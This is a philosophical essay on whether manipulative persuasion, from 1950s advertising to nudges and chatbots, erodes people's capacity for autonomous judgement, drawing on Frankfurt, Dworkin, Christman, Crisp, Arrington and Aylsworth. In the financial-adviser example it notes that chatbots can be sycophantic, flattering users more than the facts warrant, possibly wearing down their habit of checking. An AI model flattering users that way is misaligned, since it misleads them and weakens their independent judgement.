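# Whether manipulative persuasion undermines the capacities needed for autonomous judgement

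## What autonomous judgement requires and how an influence could damage it

A person is autonomous, or self-governing, when she forms her beliefs and makes her decisions by assessing the reasons for herself. Much of law, medicine and politics rests on the assumption that most adults can do this. Since the 1950s philosophers have debated how manipulation affects this ability. They first considered mass advertising, then nudges (small changes in how a choice is presented that steer people without forbidding any option) and targeted online political messages, and more recently chatbots.

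That argument involves two questions, which writers often treat as one. The first is whether an influence changed what someone thought or did, and the second is whether it left her less able to think for herself afterwards. The answers can differ. A salesman may fool a customer without impairing her later judgement. It is also possible, at least in principle, for someone to get true beliefs and decent products out of a relationship that slowly erodes her habit of checking.

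### Self-government without isolation

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), Sarah Buss and Andrea Westlund compare personal autonomy to political autonomy. When the people of a region declare themselves autonomous, they deny that outsiders have authority over them, and an individual who claims autonomy makes a similar denial about her own life. The comparison is limited because a person who governs herself is also the one governed. An observer can identify the army that dictates to a president, but it is hard to say what it means for a person's own motives to overpower her. Philosophers agree that brainwashing and addiction, the usual examples, involve a loss of self-government, but they disagree about what exactly goes wrong.

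Friends, family, culture and history shape what everyone wants, and Aylsworth points out in *Autonomy and Advertising* that a standard on which any outside influence defeated autonomy would be too demanding. Pugh (2020) argues in *Autonomy, Rationality, and Contemporary Bioethics* that too demanding a standard denies authority to people whose decisions deserve respect, while too lax a standard protects harmful decisions that are not really the person's own. A critic who holds that every advertisement destroys autonomy therefore also gives a reason, perhaps unintentionally, for taking decisions out of consumers' hands.

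Epistemic autonomy is self-government in matters of belief. Autonomy is easier to confuse with isolation here, because some philosophers have defined epistemic autonomy that way. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a volume on epistemic autonomy, Matheson and Lougheed quote Elizabeth Fricker's description of a supposedly ideal thinker who takes nobody's word for anything. Fricker does not recommend such a life. Any person who tried it would end up paranoid or badly ignorant, and John Hardwig reached much the same conclusion in 1985. Epistemic autonomy defined this way would hardly be worth protecting.

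A more useful conception of epistemic autonomy is managing one's reliance on others well. In *The Virtue of Epistemic Autonomy*, Matheson describes two people who do this badly. The Maverick insists on working everything out alone, so he knows little and keeps mistakes that a friend would have caught. The Codependent defers on nearly every question, including whom to defer to. The autonomous thinker decides when to think a matter through and when to leave it to someone else. She will often leave it to someone else because, as Matheson observes in *Why Think for Yourself?*, somebody else is better placed to answer nearly any question.

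She differs from the Codependent because she meets a condition that Thomas Scanlon set out in 1972, which Matheson and Lougheed quote with approval. An autonomous person may rely on another's judgement as long as she could give independent reasons for thinking it likely to be correct and would weigh it against contrary evidence. A heart patient usually cannot assess the drug trials behind a prescription, but she can know that her cardiologist is qualified, ask for a second opinion, and reconsider if she learns that the cardiologist earns a commission on the drug.

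### The abilities at stake

Theories of autonomy usually contain two sets of conditions. John Christman, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), calls them competency conditions, which concern what a person is able to do, and authenticity conditions, which concern whether her desires and values are in some sense her own. For autonomous judgement the main competencies are these:

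- directing attention to what is relevant
- weighing the evidence for and against
- holding a belief with confidence in proportion to that evidence
- noticing errors and correcting them
- revising one's aims as well as the means to them
- trusting one's own judgement to the right degree.

The capacities needed for autonomous judgement can fail separately. In English law, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires a patient to be able to weigh the information relevant to a treatment, as well as understand it. Pugh cites a case in which the judge found that a woman with anorexia lacked capacity because fear of gaining weight made her unable to weigh the advantages and disadvantages of eating, though she might have recited every fact correctly. Attention can fail because it is limited. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in defence of nudges that people who had to deliberate about everything would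 have no attention left for the decisions that matter to them. Engelen and Nys (2019), in *Nudging and Autonomy*, agree that a standard of constant reflection would be unrealistic. An autonomous person therefore does a great deal without reflection, but she must be able to reflect when something important comes up.

The ability to revise one's aims is the most contested requirement. Some philosophers hold that an autonomous person must be able to change her mind when she discovers good reason to. Others, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on personal autonomy explains, think that someone can act autonomously on a commitment so deep that she could not will herself to give it up. A person can also trust herself too much, as the Maverick does, or too little. Paul Benson and other philosophers who stress the social side of autonomy argue that a person without enough respect for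 her own judgement cannot form a point of view that is truly hers, however well she reasons.

The capacity for judgement is the lasting ability to judge well, and its exercise is the use of that ability in a particular case. A competent driver who is looking at her phone has the capacity to drive well but is not exercising it. A person can also lack autonomy in one part of life and have it in others. Christman's example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is the addicted smoker, who may be helpless about cigarettes but autonomous in everything else.

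### When a desire is one's own

Much of the philosophical writing on manipulation concerns authenticity, and it draws most on the accounts of Harry Frankfurt, Gerald Dworkin and Christman. The three accounts differ on a hard case in which a cult has brainwashed a woman into wanting to move to its compound, so thoroughly that she is glad to want it.

Frankfurt's 1971 account depends on a hierarchy of desires. Wanting a cigarette is a first-order desire. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires, such as wanting not to want cigarettes. A second-order volition is a second-order desire that a particular desire be the one that moves her to act. A person governs herself when she acts on a desire that such a volition endorses. An addict who hates her craving but gives in to it therefore doesn't govern herself, while one who has no objection to her craving does, even if neither could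 resist. Frankfurt was writing about free will, but later writers adopted his account as a model of autonomy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*.

For Frankfurt, the origin of a person's higher-order desires does not matter. The cult member wants to move and wholeheartedly endorses wanting it, so she counts as autonomous. Many philosophers find that hard to accept. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* gives the standard objection: a hypnotist could tamper with someone's second-order desires, and her hierarchy of desires could then look the same as that of a person who had reached them by reflection. A related objection is that if a second-order desire needs a third-order desire to make it one's own, the third needs a fourth, and the series has no end. Frankfurt replied that it can stop at a decisive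 commitment, one that the person makes without reservation and sees no reason to reconsider. This reply addresses the charge that the stopping point is arbitrary, but it is less helpful in the cult member's case, because a competent brainwasher tries to leave her without reservations.

Dworkin also began from endorsement, but he added that a person's reflection must be independent, meaning that nobody has subverted it by manipulation. The cult member fails this requirement because her brainwashers produced her approval of the desire, so that approval cannot make the desire hers. It is difficult to say which influences subvert reflection and which, like a good education, improve it. By 1988 Dworkin no longer required people to identify with their desires. He required something closer to an ability, that of asking whether they identify with them. If the cult has left its member unable even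 to ask, she lacks autonomy on this version too. If she can ask but always answers yes because of her conditioning, the independence requirement is still needed to explain why she lacks autonomy.

Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) shifted the test to how a desire came about, holding that no person is self-made. Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993) reproduces Christman's three conditions. First, the person did not resist the desire's development while attending to it, or would not have resisted had she attended. Second, her lack of resistance did not depend on factors that inhibit self-reflection. Third, her reflection is at least minimally rational and free of self-deception. For the cult member, the test is whether she would have resisted the desire if she could have seen clearly how the leader worked on her. If so, the desire is not hers, however much she likes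 having it.

A cult might also train its members to approve of the training. Christman raises this possibility against a similar proposal by Robert Young, noting that conditioning could be strong enough to survive full knowledge of where a desire came from. The condition about inhibited reflection is meant to stop such approval from counting. This seems right, but it brings back Dworkin's difficulty, because someone must now say which factors inhibit reflection. Cases in which a person rejects the process that produced a desire are also awkward. A pianist may endorse her love of music but resent the father who forced her to practise, and few people would say that her love of music is not her own.

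The later version of Christman's test for autonomy requires that a person would not feel alienated from a value after sustained reflection on its history. Quante (2012) reproduces this version in *Autonomous by default* and objects that "alienation" covers too much. If only deep alienation defeats autonomy, the test is too easy to pass, and if any alienation does, it demands more than ordinary people can manage.

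These theories are mainly about desires, and in 1991 Christman left open whether the historical test extends to beliefs. There is reason to think history matters for beliefs too. Matheson borrows from Marina Oshana the case of Harriet, a contented and subservient wife who wishes to serve because she believes she is inferior to her husband, a belief the people around her have reinforced. Harriet has fully absorbed this belief, but Matheson denies that absorbing a belief is enough to make holding it autonomous.

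A desire or belief can fail to be someone's own whether or not her abilities have been damaged. The cult member might still compare mortgage offers well and spot a bad argument about anything except the cult. Another victim of indoctrination might have lost the ability to question any of her attitudes. Yet both women's desire to move to the compound could fail Dworkin's and Christman's tests.

### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

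Brainwashing is rare, and manipulation usually looks more like a case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), where Tonya plans to do one thing and Irving wants her to do another. For example, Tonya might plan to spend her savings on a training course, while Irving wants her to put the money into his café.

Irving might show Tonya the café's accounts and argue that the course will add little to her salary. This is rational persuasion, which influences someone by offering reasons and evidence they can assess. Tonya can check the figures and respond with her own arguments. Or he might use coercion, threatening to report her unlicensed lodger to the landlord unless she pays. Her reasoning may be perfectly sound when she gives in, because the threat works by making it worse for her to refuse.

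Manipulation covers much of what lies between rational persuasion and coercion. Irving might make Tonya feel guilty about preferring the course, exaggerate the café's prospects, or dwell on the one thing about going back to study that frightens her. Manipulation in this sense is influence, other than force or threat, that works by leading someone to respond badly to reasons, though philosophers dispute its exact definition. The borders are not sharp. If Irving says he will end the friendship unless she invests, the tactic is partly a threat, but most people would still call it manipulative.

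In one tactic from the encyclopedia's list, Irving might remind Tonya of her past mistakes until she doubts her own judgement and leaves the decision to him. Unlike guilt and exaggeration, which target her decision about the café, this tactic targets an ability she needs for every choice, so if it succeeds, the effect could easily outlast that decision.

### Three claims about damage

Critics of manipulation may be making any of three claims, and each needs different evidence.

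The single-decision claim is that manipulation makes a particular belief or choice less autonomous. Frankfurt's, Dworkin's and Christman's accounts are designed to assess such claims. The erosion claim is that manipulation leaves people less able to judge for themselves later, even when no one is manipulating them. Engelen and Nys make nearly the same distinction when they separate a short-term worry about each nudged choice from a long-term worry that a world full of nudges wears down people's capacities. They then set the long-term worry aside, as does much of the literature.

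According to the conditions claim, manipulation deprives people of what they need to develop or use the ability to judge autonomously, such as rival views and criticism. The claim starts from the fact that autonomy depends on other people. Matheson, following Heidi Grasswick, notes that children acquire the tools of inquiry from others, and that adults need others too, because thinking well involves considering different perspectives and answering for one's reasons. Christman (2025) explains in *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* that the social "scaffolding" Joel Anderson describes includes technology and the built environment as well as personal relations.

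The erosion claim is the hardest of the three to establish. To support it, a study would have to find worse judgement on new questions, with the influencer absent, lasting over time, against a fair comparison case. Each requirement rules out something that could pass for erosion:

- New questions rule out leftover misinformation. Someone who has heard a lie about a product will go on misjudging that product until she learns better, with her abilities intact.
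- The influencer's absence rules out interference with the exercise of judgement. Tonya may reason badly only while Irving is in the room.
- Persistence rules out passing states such as fatigue, or anger after an argument.
- A comparison case, meaning what the person would otherwise have seen, asked or done, rules out changes that would have happened anyway.

The last requirement is easy to get wrong. *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (2026), a three-group experiment on teaching about climate change, illustrates it. One group worked with an AI tool that prompted students to think instead of giving them conclusions. The researchers added a group that carried out an inquiry without AI, because otherwise any benefit of inquiry itself would have looked like a benefit of the tool. The study does not test manipulation, but studies of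 manipulation need a similar control. Comparing people who have seen manipulative advertisements with people who have seen no advertisements will not isolate the effect of manipulation, since the groups also differ in how much advertising they have seen.

A study could test whether people's judgement has worsened by giving them a mixture of good and bad advice and recording how well they tell the two apart. Alternatively, it could ask how sure they are of each answer and compare their confidence with their accuracy. Either measure would be better than recording only whether people defer more, because deferring more can be sensible.

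Recent writing on AI often states the erosion claim without evidence of this kind. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) warns that repeatedly relying on chatbots for reasoning could erode capacities that people need in knowledge work. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) similarly warns that people who habitually defer to chatbots without checking could lose, among other things, the ability to think for themselves. Both warnings are mainly about reliance, which can happen without manipulation. Relying on a calculator, for example, may weaken mental arithmetic. Evidence that reliance weakens a skill would therefore not show that manipulation does, unless the manipulation produced the reliance.

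### One person, three kinds of damage

Suppose Nadia is buying a used car. The salesman tells her, falsely, that another buyer is coming at noon. She hurries, does not read the service history, and buys a car with a failing gearbox. The single-decision claim fits this case well, because the lie drew her attention away from relevant information. Nothing yet suggests that her capacity for judgement has eroded. A month later she compares refrigerators as carefully as before, and possibly more so, because people who discover they were deceived sometimes become warier.

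Suppose instead that Nadia has had the same financial adviser for eight years, and that he praises her good sense whenever she takes his recommendations. (A chatbot could play this part, since some tend towards sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users more than the facts warrant.) At first she compares his fees with those of other firms, but after a few years she stops. Then he retires, and a stranger sends her a plan that costs three times the going rate, which she signs. She has made this mistake on a new question and without the flatterer present, and if she makes it again the following year, the change has lasted.

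That looks like erosion, but Nadia still needs to be compared with a client whose adviser was equally reliable and never paid a compliment. That client might also have stopped checking, because checking a reliable adviser seldom turns up a problem. Flattery would explain only the difference between the two clients. It would also help to know whether Nadia can compare the fees competently when a friend tells her to. If she can, she still has the skill to weigh evidence, and the loss is in noticing when to use it and in how much she trusts advisers. That loss is probably easier to repair.

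In the last version, nobody lies to Nadia or flatters her. Her town council has kept engineers' objections to a new dam out of the newspaper and public meetings, and everyone she knows thinks the dam is safe. Given what she has heard, her confidence is reasonable. The conditions claim applies because she has no means of noticing the error. Her abilities may be untouched, and if someone gives her the engineers' report, she may read it closely and change her mind. But if she had grown up in a place where no one ever disagreed in public, she might never have learned to treat an objection as anything but an insult. She would then do poorly on a test of her judgement on new questions, but without an earlier measurement, the result could not show whether she had lost the ability or never had the chance to develop it.

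## 1957 to 1987: whether advertising gives people desires that are not their own

*The Hidden Persuaders* (1957), a best-seller by the American journalist Vance Packard, described motivational research, in which advertising firms used psychology to find needs and wishes that customers were barely aware of. *Advertising and Behavior Control* (Arrington, 1982) gives examples. An advertiser could sell air conditioners to people who felt unsafe at night, because the hum covered small noises. Advertisements for cake mix glamorised the "creative" housewife, on the theory that baking a cake symbolised giving birth. In his book, Packard wrote that much of this looked like a step backwards in humanity's long struggle to become "rational and self-guiding".

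Packard's complaint concerns people's ability to govern themselves, so it is close to the erosion claim. Over the next thirty years, most of the philosophers who took up the subject asked the narrower question of whether the desires advertising produces really belong to the people who have them.

Some of Packard's evidence came from the persuaders. He quoted Ernest Dichter, an influential consultant, who had told agencies in 1941 that a successful agency manipulates motives and develops a need for goods the public may not even have wanted. Dichter had reason to exaggerate the power of this service because he was selling it, and another consultant soon exaggerated much more.

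### The cinema experiment

On 12 September 1957 a market researcher named James Vicary told reporters in New York that he had raised sales at a cinema with messages too brief for anyone to see. According to Vokey's *Subliminal Messages*, which pieces together the details from newspapers and magazines of the time, his company had supposedly spent six weeks flashing "Eat Popcorn" and "Drink Coke" for a third of a millisecond every five seconds during films in Fort Lee, New Jersey. Vicary claimed that popcorn sales had risen by almost 58% and Coke sales by 18%, although BBC News' *Does subliminal advertising actually work?* gives the two figures the other way round. He called the method subliminal advertising because it worked below the threshold of awareness. Britain and Australia banned it, and the American broadcasters' association forbade its members to use it.

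Vicary never published the study. The cinema's manager told *Motion Picture Daily* that the messages had had no effect, according to a BBC report quoted in Boing Boing's *Testing subliminal advertising (again)* (2015). In January 1958 American regulators and members of Congress watched a television programme containing the popcorn message. One senator joked that he thought he wanted a hot dog, according to Appel's *Of Sex and Ice Cubes*, a history for the American advertising agencies' trade association. The Canadian Broadcasting Corporation tried the method the same year, flashing "Call Now" 352 times during a popular Sunday programme. Nobody called, and none of the roughly 500 viewers who wrote in to guess the message got it right, though almost half of them reported having felt hungry or thirsty.

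An independent research company also ran a controlled test of Vicary's machine and found no increase in sales. In 1962 Vicary told an interviewer that he had only a little data, "too small to be meaningful". Vokey concludes that the experiment never took place. Vicary did not quite admit that, but the sales figures were worthless either way.

Later research has given the idea little support. The encyclopedia entry *Advertising, Subliminal* reports no successful replication of any such effect in conditions resembling real advertising. *Beyond Vicary's fantasies* (Karremans, Stroebe and Claus, 2006) calls Vicary's study a hoax but reports a small effect of subliminal brand names on choices in the laboratory. Huestegge's *Effects of subliminal brand priming on subsequent consumer choice?* reports a failed attempt to replicate an effect of this kind.

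Philosophers kept using the story anyway. Arrington repeated it in 1982, as did Roger Crisp (1987) in *Persuasive advertising, autonomy, and the creation of desire*. In both papers the cinema sold ice cream instead of popcorn, a version that probably reached them through Packard's book. The Spectator (1958) had already pointed out that Packard took his cinema story from the *Sunday Times*, which refused to name its sources, and had asked whether everyone had been hoaxed.

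Philosophers kept using the example of subliminal advertising because it is convenient. If a desire reaches a person by a route she cannot notice, she has no opportunity to consider it. Philosophers can ask what is wrong with that whether or not any cinema has managed it, just as they can discuss Frankfurt's willing addict although he is fictional.

Crisp, however, relied more on the cinema story. He called subliminal suggestion the most extreme form of persuasive advertising, which tries to create a desire by means other than information about the product. Milder forms were repetition and puffery, the use of exaggerated or suggestive claims. Without the cinema story, there is no demonstrated case of the extreme form, and Crisp needs separate grounds for thinking that a glamorous lipstick advertisement works in a similar way.

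### Wants that production creates

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith had a different objection to advertising. Economists usually defend higher production by pointing to the wants it satisfies. In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society* (1958), Galbraith argued that this defence fails if production also creates those wants. He imagined a man whom demons fill each morning with a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware or chamber pots. If the demons come uninvited, it makes sense to find him the goods. But if he raised the demons himself, and trying to satisfy them only stirs them up further, he might be better off with fewer demons.

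Galbraith's objection applies only when the process that satisfies a want also produces it, whether or not the want is foolish. He allowed that wants could have bizarre or even immoral origins and that a society might still do well to satisfy them. But he compared someone who praises production that creates the wants it satisfies to an onlooker who applauds a squirrel for keeping up with a wheel that the squirrel itself is turning. He thought that much production in an affluent society is of this kind, and that advertising is the most direct link between making goods and making people want them.

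Friedrich Hayek, an economist who disagreed with Galbraith on most political questions, replied in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961). He agreed that people would not want most things if nobody produced them. He thought that only the wants for food, shelter and sex were innate, and that people learn the rest by seeing what others enjoy. But he denied that this makes learned wants unimportant. Nobody wanted novels before they existed, and Hayek's own taste for Jane Austen did not originate with him. He argued that Galbraith's reasoning would make literature nearly worthless.

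Hayek's argument about literature answers the charge that a desire is suspect because it came from outside, but it doesn't answer the charge of manipulation. A teacher who lends a pupil *Emma* gives her a new taste, and the pupil can read the book and decide whether it is any good. A perfume company might also give her a new taste, by making her afraid that no one will want her. Both tastes came from outside, from someone with an interest in spreading them. If something is wrong with the second, it is the way the company produced it.

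Hayek's other argument comes closer. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if producers could deliberately determine what consumers want, but he denied that they can. He argued that each producer competes with all the others, consumers learn from one another as well as from advertisements, and every consumer can still choose among the offers. This reasonably answers the claim that producers determine wants, but manipulation requires much less. In the café example, Irving can frighten Tonya out of her training course without determining her wants, even if other people are making her rival offers.

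Competition also protects people better against some tactics than others. A perfume company has a motive to expose a competitor's false claim about ingredients. It has much less motive to tell customers that they needn't worry about being unwanted, since the same worry sells its own perfume. A shopper could choose freely among twenty brands and still get no help with the worry that made her want perfume.

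### Arrington's defence and Crisp's reply

Arrington extended Hayek's point into a general defence of advertising. He divided the complaint about autonomy into four questions: whether the consumer's desire is autonomous, whether it is rational, whether she chooses freely, and whether the advertiser controls her. On each he concluded that advertising sometimes violates autonomy, but probably not often. Crisp replied on all four questions and concluded that persuasive advertising always violates autonomy.

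On autonomous desire, Arrington imagines watching a television advertisement for Grecian Formula 16, a product for greying hair, and suddenly wanting to be young again. The advertisement caused the desire, but as Hayek had shown, a desire can be a person's own even if it has an outside cause. Arrington instead uses Frankfurt's test, which is whether he accepts the desire. He rejects his desire for a brand of steak sauce whose advertisements he cannot stand, much as a kleptomaniac rejects the urge to steal, so if he buys the sauce, advertising has violated his autonomy. He accepts most of the other desires that advertising gives him, and his evidence is that he often buys the same products again without regret.

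Crisp replies that the Grecian Formula example is too innocent, because Arrington may already have wanted to look younger. He proposes a different advertisement, in which a man uses the product and then appears in a position of authority, surrounded by admiring women. A viewer who buys the product may tell himself that he wants to look young, while his real reasons are unconscious desires for power and sex that the advertisement has linked to the product. He is unaware of these reasons, so he cannot consider them, and he could not accept them as good reasons for buying it.

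Crisp's main argument uses Frankfurt's own idea of second-order desires. Many people have a strong second-order desire not to be manipulated without their knowledge and for no good reason. A desire produced by persuasive advertising conflicts with this one, however much the person likes the product. The phrase "for no good reason" allows for cases such as the theatre, where a skilled actor works on the audience through body language they don't consciously notice. They are happy with this because it is part of the entertainment. Shoppers, however, are trying to judge products on their merits, and manipulation defeats that purpose.

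Crisp is right that repeat purchases prove little, because successful manipulation would also bring customers back, but his argument has two weaknesses. First, he anticipates that some people will deny having the second-order desire he describes, and he answers that they ought to have it and that its absence may itself be evidence of profound manipulation, so no one's answer could count against him. Second, he replaces Frankfurt's test, whether a person wants a given desire to move her, with the test of whether she objects to how she acquired it. A woman may resent the advertisement that introduced her to a lipstick and still be glad to want the lipstick, like the pianist with her music. Crisp's test is in effect a historical one of the kind Christman proposed in 1991, but he does not say how someone should weigh a bad history against present approval.

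### Adventure in a lipstick

Arrington's second question is whether advertising makes people's desires irrational. He argues that a rational desire requires knowing only the relevant facts about a product, since nobody knows all of them, and that what is relevant depends on what the person already wants. Revlon promised that its Pongo Peach colour would be an "adventure in paradise", which is literally false. But a buyer may want the feeling of adventure, and that feeling is real if she gets it. Theodore Levitt of the Harvard Business School had argued similarly in 1970 that people buy cosmetics for hope and adventure, and would enjoy them less if advertisements described only their chemical effects.

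Crisp answers that a desire cannot be rational if other people have induced it against the person's will and without her knowledge. He argues that a buyer could not justify her purchase by saying that she has an unconscious desire for adventure and that advertising has linked it with the product. He also predicts that an advertisement would fail if it said openly, "Do you have a feeling of adventure? Then use this brand of cosmetics." The same approach might work for a mountain-climbing course, he thinks, because climbing does offer adventure.

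The comparison with mountain climbing helps detect a connection that works only while nobody examines it, but it doesn't show that puffery always relies on one. Many buyers know that a lipstick will not take them to paradise and enjoy the fantasy anyway, as they would a film. Arrington's case is stronger still for products whose appeal depends on other buyers. If a buyer wants to feel fashionable, and everyone is buying shirts with an alligator on them, the shirt may do what the advertisements promise. His case is much weaker for promises of promotion or sexual success, which hair dye seldom delivers.

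Arrington adds that the market will correct misleading promises, because disappointed customers do not come back. The economist Philip Nelson had gone further in 1978. He argued that heavily advertising a bad product does not pay, so a shopper who picks the most advertised brand for a silly reason still gets a good buy, and her irrationality does her no harm. Crisp replies that this works only if customers judge the product on its merits once they have tried it. If the advertising keeps them buying regardless, heavy advertising is no sign of quality. He also thinks that losing one's autonomy is itself a harm. Most people would refuse to let someone else run their lives, even if the arrangement would bring them more of everything else they value. Neither Crisp nor Arrington offers data on whether disappointed customers keep buying.

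### Electrodes and sports cars

The third question concerns free choice. Arrington holds that a person acts freely if she acts for a reason that she thinks justifies the act. Acting on a whim can still be voluntary if she would have acted differently had she been aware of a good reason to. He tests this on his own urge to buy a Mazda RX-7, a sports car. If he bought the car knowing that the payments would leave his family dangerously short of food, he would be acting under a compulsion. In fact he has the urge but doesn't buy the car, so the advertisement has not compelled him.

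Crisp objects with a thought experiment in which an Evil Genius has implanted electrodes in his brain and makes him dance a jig. Asked why he is dancing, Crisp would say that he enjoys it. That reason satisfies him, so Arrington's account implies that he is dancing freely, which is absurd. Being able to give a reason is therefore not enough for freedom. Arrington can partly reply by appealing to his condition about voluntary action. If the electrodes kept Crisp dancing after someone warned him that the floor was about to collapse, the dance would be involuntary by Arrington's standard.

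Most advertisements would pass that test, since most people who see a car advertised do not buy it. Crisp is less optimistic and thinks the cinema customers would probably have bought their ice cream even after learning where the craving came from. The hoax does matter to his argument here, because these customers are imaginary and he has no real examples of a craving that persists in this way.

Arrington's fourth question is whether advertisers control consumers. For him, control requires that the controller intend another person to perform a particular act, that this intention bring the act about, and that the controller intend to ensure that all the act's necessary conditions are met. The third condition is supposed to separate brainwashing from teaching. A brainwasher arranges everything needed for the belief, while a teacher offers material that students may accept or reject according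 to their own interests. Arrington argues that advertisers rely on desires for youth, power or adventure that consumers already have, and so influence consumers without controlling them.

This is a very demanding standard for control. Crisp's Evil Genius could make him dance by exploiting a desire for power that he already had, and he would still be under the Genius's control. A confidence trickster likewise relies on his victim's greed without having to create it. Aylsworth makes the same point in *Autonomy and Manipulation* (2022), where he says that a Coca-Cola advertisement can manipulate a customer without having made him thirsty.

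Crisp proposes instead that one person controls another's behaviour by causing her to act for reasons that she could not accept as good ones. A student can learn how she came by her beliefs and still hold them, whereas a victim of brainwashing could not. This account distinguishes teaching from brainwashing better, but it may count too much as control. It does not require any intention to control, so an honest adviser who gives a client a bad argument might qualify as controlling her.

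Arrington and Crisp both define their terms in ways that favour their conclusions. Arrington requires something close to compulsion for a violation of autonomy, so violations are rare on his account. Crisp finds a violation in all persuasive advertising because he describes it as working on unconscious desires without the buyer noticing, a picture Packard had popularised. That description does not fit an advertisement whose appeal the buyer notices and enjoys, even if it contains no information. Crisp's conclusion is therefore most convincing for advertising that depends on going unnoticed, and he does not establish how much advertising does.

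John Waide also criticises advertising, in a paper from the same year that Vaidya reprints in *Advertising, Marketing, and the Consumer*, but he finds Arrington persuasive about autonomy. Waide objects to advertisements that associate products with friendship, esteem or excitement, which the products seldom provide. He bases his objection on the virtues and vices that such advertising encourages.

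### Beliefs that a person would not assert

In 1983, Paul Santilli had taken a stricter view than Crisp. He held that advertising which persuades by irrational means denigrates human reason and is always immoral, even when it serves a good end. He also held that arousing a desire is a rational process only if the person first knows what she needs. Crisp thought this too strong, because if an informative newspaper advertisement made him want a new tennis racket he didn't need, the desire would seem rational enough.

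Neither of them explained in detail what happens in a person's mind once an advertisement has manipulated her. Robert Noggle offered an account in 1995, which Aylsworth sets out. An ordinary belief fits with a person's other beliefs. She forms it, and can revise it, by ordinary means of finding things out. She can discover it by introspection and is normally willing to assert it to herself. A "quasi-belief", as Noggle calls it, has none of these features but can still move her to act. It is discordant if it contradicts one of her ordinary beliefs.

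A man who sees an advertisement in which attractive people drink Coca-Cola may form a quasi-belief that drinking it will make him sexier. If asked whether a soft drink can do that, he would laugh, but he still reaches for the Coke. According to Aylsworth, he then acts on an alien desire, one that is not really his own. Aylsworth's account is more precise than Crisp's talk of unconscious links, and it explains how someone can approve of a desire and yet be mistaken about what it is based on.

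It is hard to know how often this happens. By definition the man cannot report his quasi-belief, so an observer has to infer it from his behaviour, which could have a simpler cause. Perhaps the advertisement made Coke pleasant to think about without leading him to represent anything false. Anne Cunningham argued in 2003 that advertising does not generally create discordant quasi-beliefs. Aylsworth replies that it can, which is surely correct but compatible with her claim.

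### Manipulation that a person would accept

Noggle called such alien desires deeply repugnant, whether or not they benefit the person. Aylsworth thinks this condemns too much. In his counterexample, Samantha has tried everything to give up smoking, so she goes to a hypnotist and tells him she doesn't care how he gets her to stop. He succeeds by exploiting an unconscious fear. He has bypassed her reasoning entirely, but it would be odd to conclude that he has violated her autonomy, and she may well have more of it than before.

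Aylsworth then describes two people who get their news from social media. The company that supplies Maya's news wants her to stay on its site as long as possible. It shows her stories and advertisements that play on her unconscious fears, and she buys things she doesn't need. Ricardo has told his favourite site that he wants to read a wide range of opinions, but he keeps going back to a few partisan outlets. The site's advertisements subtly suggest that reading more widely will make him sexually attractive. He starts to read more widely as a result, but believes he does so because he enjoys the new sources. Crisp's and Noggle's arguments both seem to imply that it is wrong to influence either of them in this way.

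Aylsworth separates the two cases with Christman's historical test, which asks whether the person would accept the process that produced the desire if she reflected on it. Maya would not, but Ricardo might, since the manipulation served an aim he had stated himself. Aylsworth concedes that Ricardo might instead be disgusted, which would make the desire alien, but his argument requires only that someone could accept such treatment. He sees this as refining Crisp's position, because Crisp objected to manipulation "for no good reason" and so left room for manipulation with a good one. Aylsworth still thinks that the great majority of manipulative advertising fails the test, since few people would agree to have desires planted in them for someone else's profit.

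American tobacco companies fought a requirement to put graphic images on cigarette packets, and the judges agreed that the images were designed to provoke emotion instead of informing. If bypassing reason is always wrong, the companies were at least partly right to object. But on Aylsworth's view, it matters more whether smokers would accept being frightened in this way, and those who want to stop smoking might.

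Ricardo's case is less secure than Samantha's, however, because she agreed to hypnosis beforehand, while he only filled in a questionnaire about news. The company had to guess that he would not mind the rest, and it had an interest in guessing so because it profits from the manipulation. Asking Ricardo first would be safer, but a suggestion about sex appeal might then stop working.

A harder case for Aylsworth is a person whose standards of reflection come partly from advertising. He raises a version of this case in which an exercise app nags its users to keep up a daily activity streak. He would accept the nagging, but notes that his wish to exercise might come from an unrealistic ideal of the body that others had forced on him. He therefore requires a person to examine the underlying desire as well as the momentary one.

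Suppose that Elena has seen thousands of advertisements since childhood in which thin women are happy and admired, and that she now uses a diet app that shames her when she eats too much. She reflects on the shaming and accepts it because it helps her stay thin. She then reflects on her wish to be thin. She knows that advertising strongly influenced it, and she is grateful because she believes that a woman who lets herself go has no self-respect, a belief that also came from the advertisements.

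Christman's other conditions might disqualify Elena's approval. Aylsworth uses the one about rationality and self-deception to exclude a brainwashed cult member. But Elena is not confused or deceiving herself, and her reasoning is sound given its starting point. If she passes the test, an advertiser can satisfy it by shaping people's standards early enough. If she fails because advertising shaped her standards, it will be hard for anyone to pass, since everyone learned their standards from somebody, as Hayek would have pointed out.

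One way to improve the test would be to examine how well Elena can understand and consider an opposing view. She may have friends who care little about their weight. If she can explain why they live as they do and seriously consider that they may be right, her approval of her own desire counts for something. It counts for much less if she can see them only as women who have given up. But this would test her abilities, and the result could be the same whether or not any particular desire of hers came from an advertisement.

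### One purchase at a time

Hardly any argument since Galbraith's is about abilities of that kind. Suppose Crisp is right about Coca-Cola and a woman's craving for it is not her own. Crisp's argument does not imply that she will choose badly when she picks a pension the next day, because the unconscious link that moved her involved only one drink. Even if she also holds a quasi-belief in Noggle's sense, she can still read the pension documents with full competence.

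Arrington's defence is limited in the same way. He is content with the things he buys, but someone whose judgement had declined after decades of advertising might be equally content. Arrington cannot tell by introspection whether his own judgement has declined, because he would need a comparison case. His four questions, like Aylsworth's test, each assess a particular desire, choice or act, so they bear on the single-decision claim. An advertisement that Arrington would defend could still be one of many that together slowly weaken their audience's abilities.

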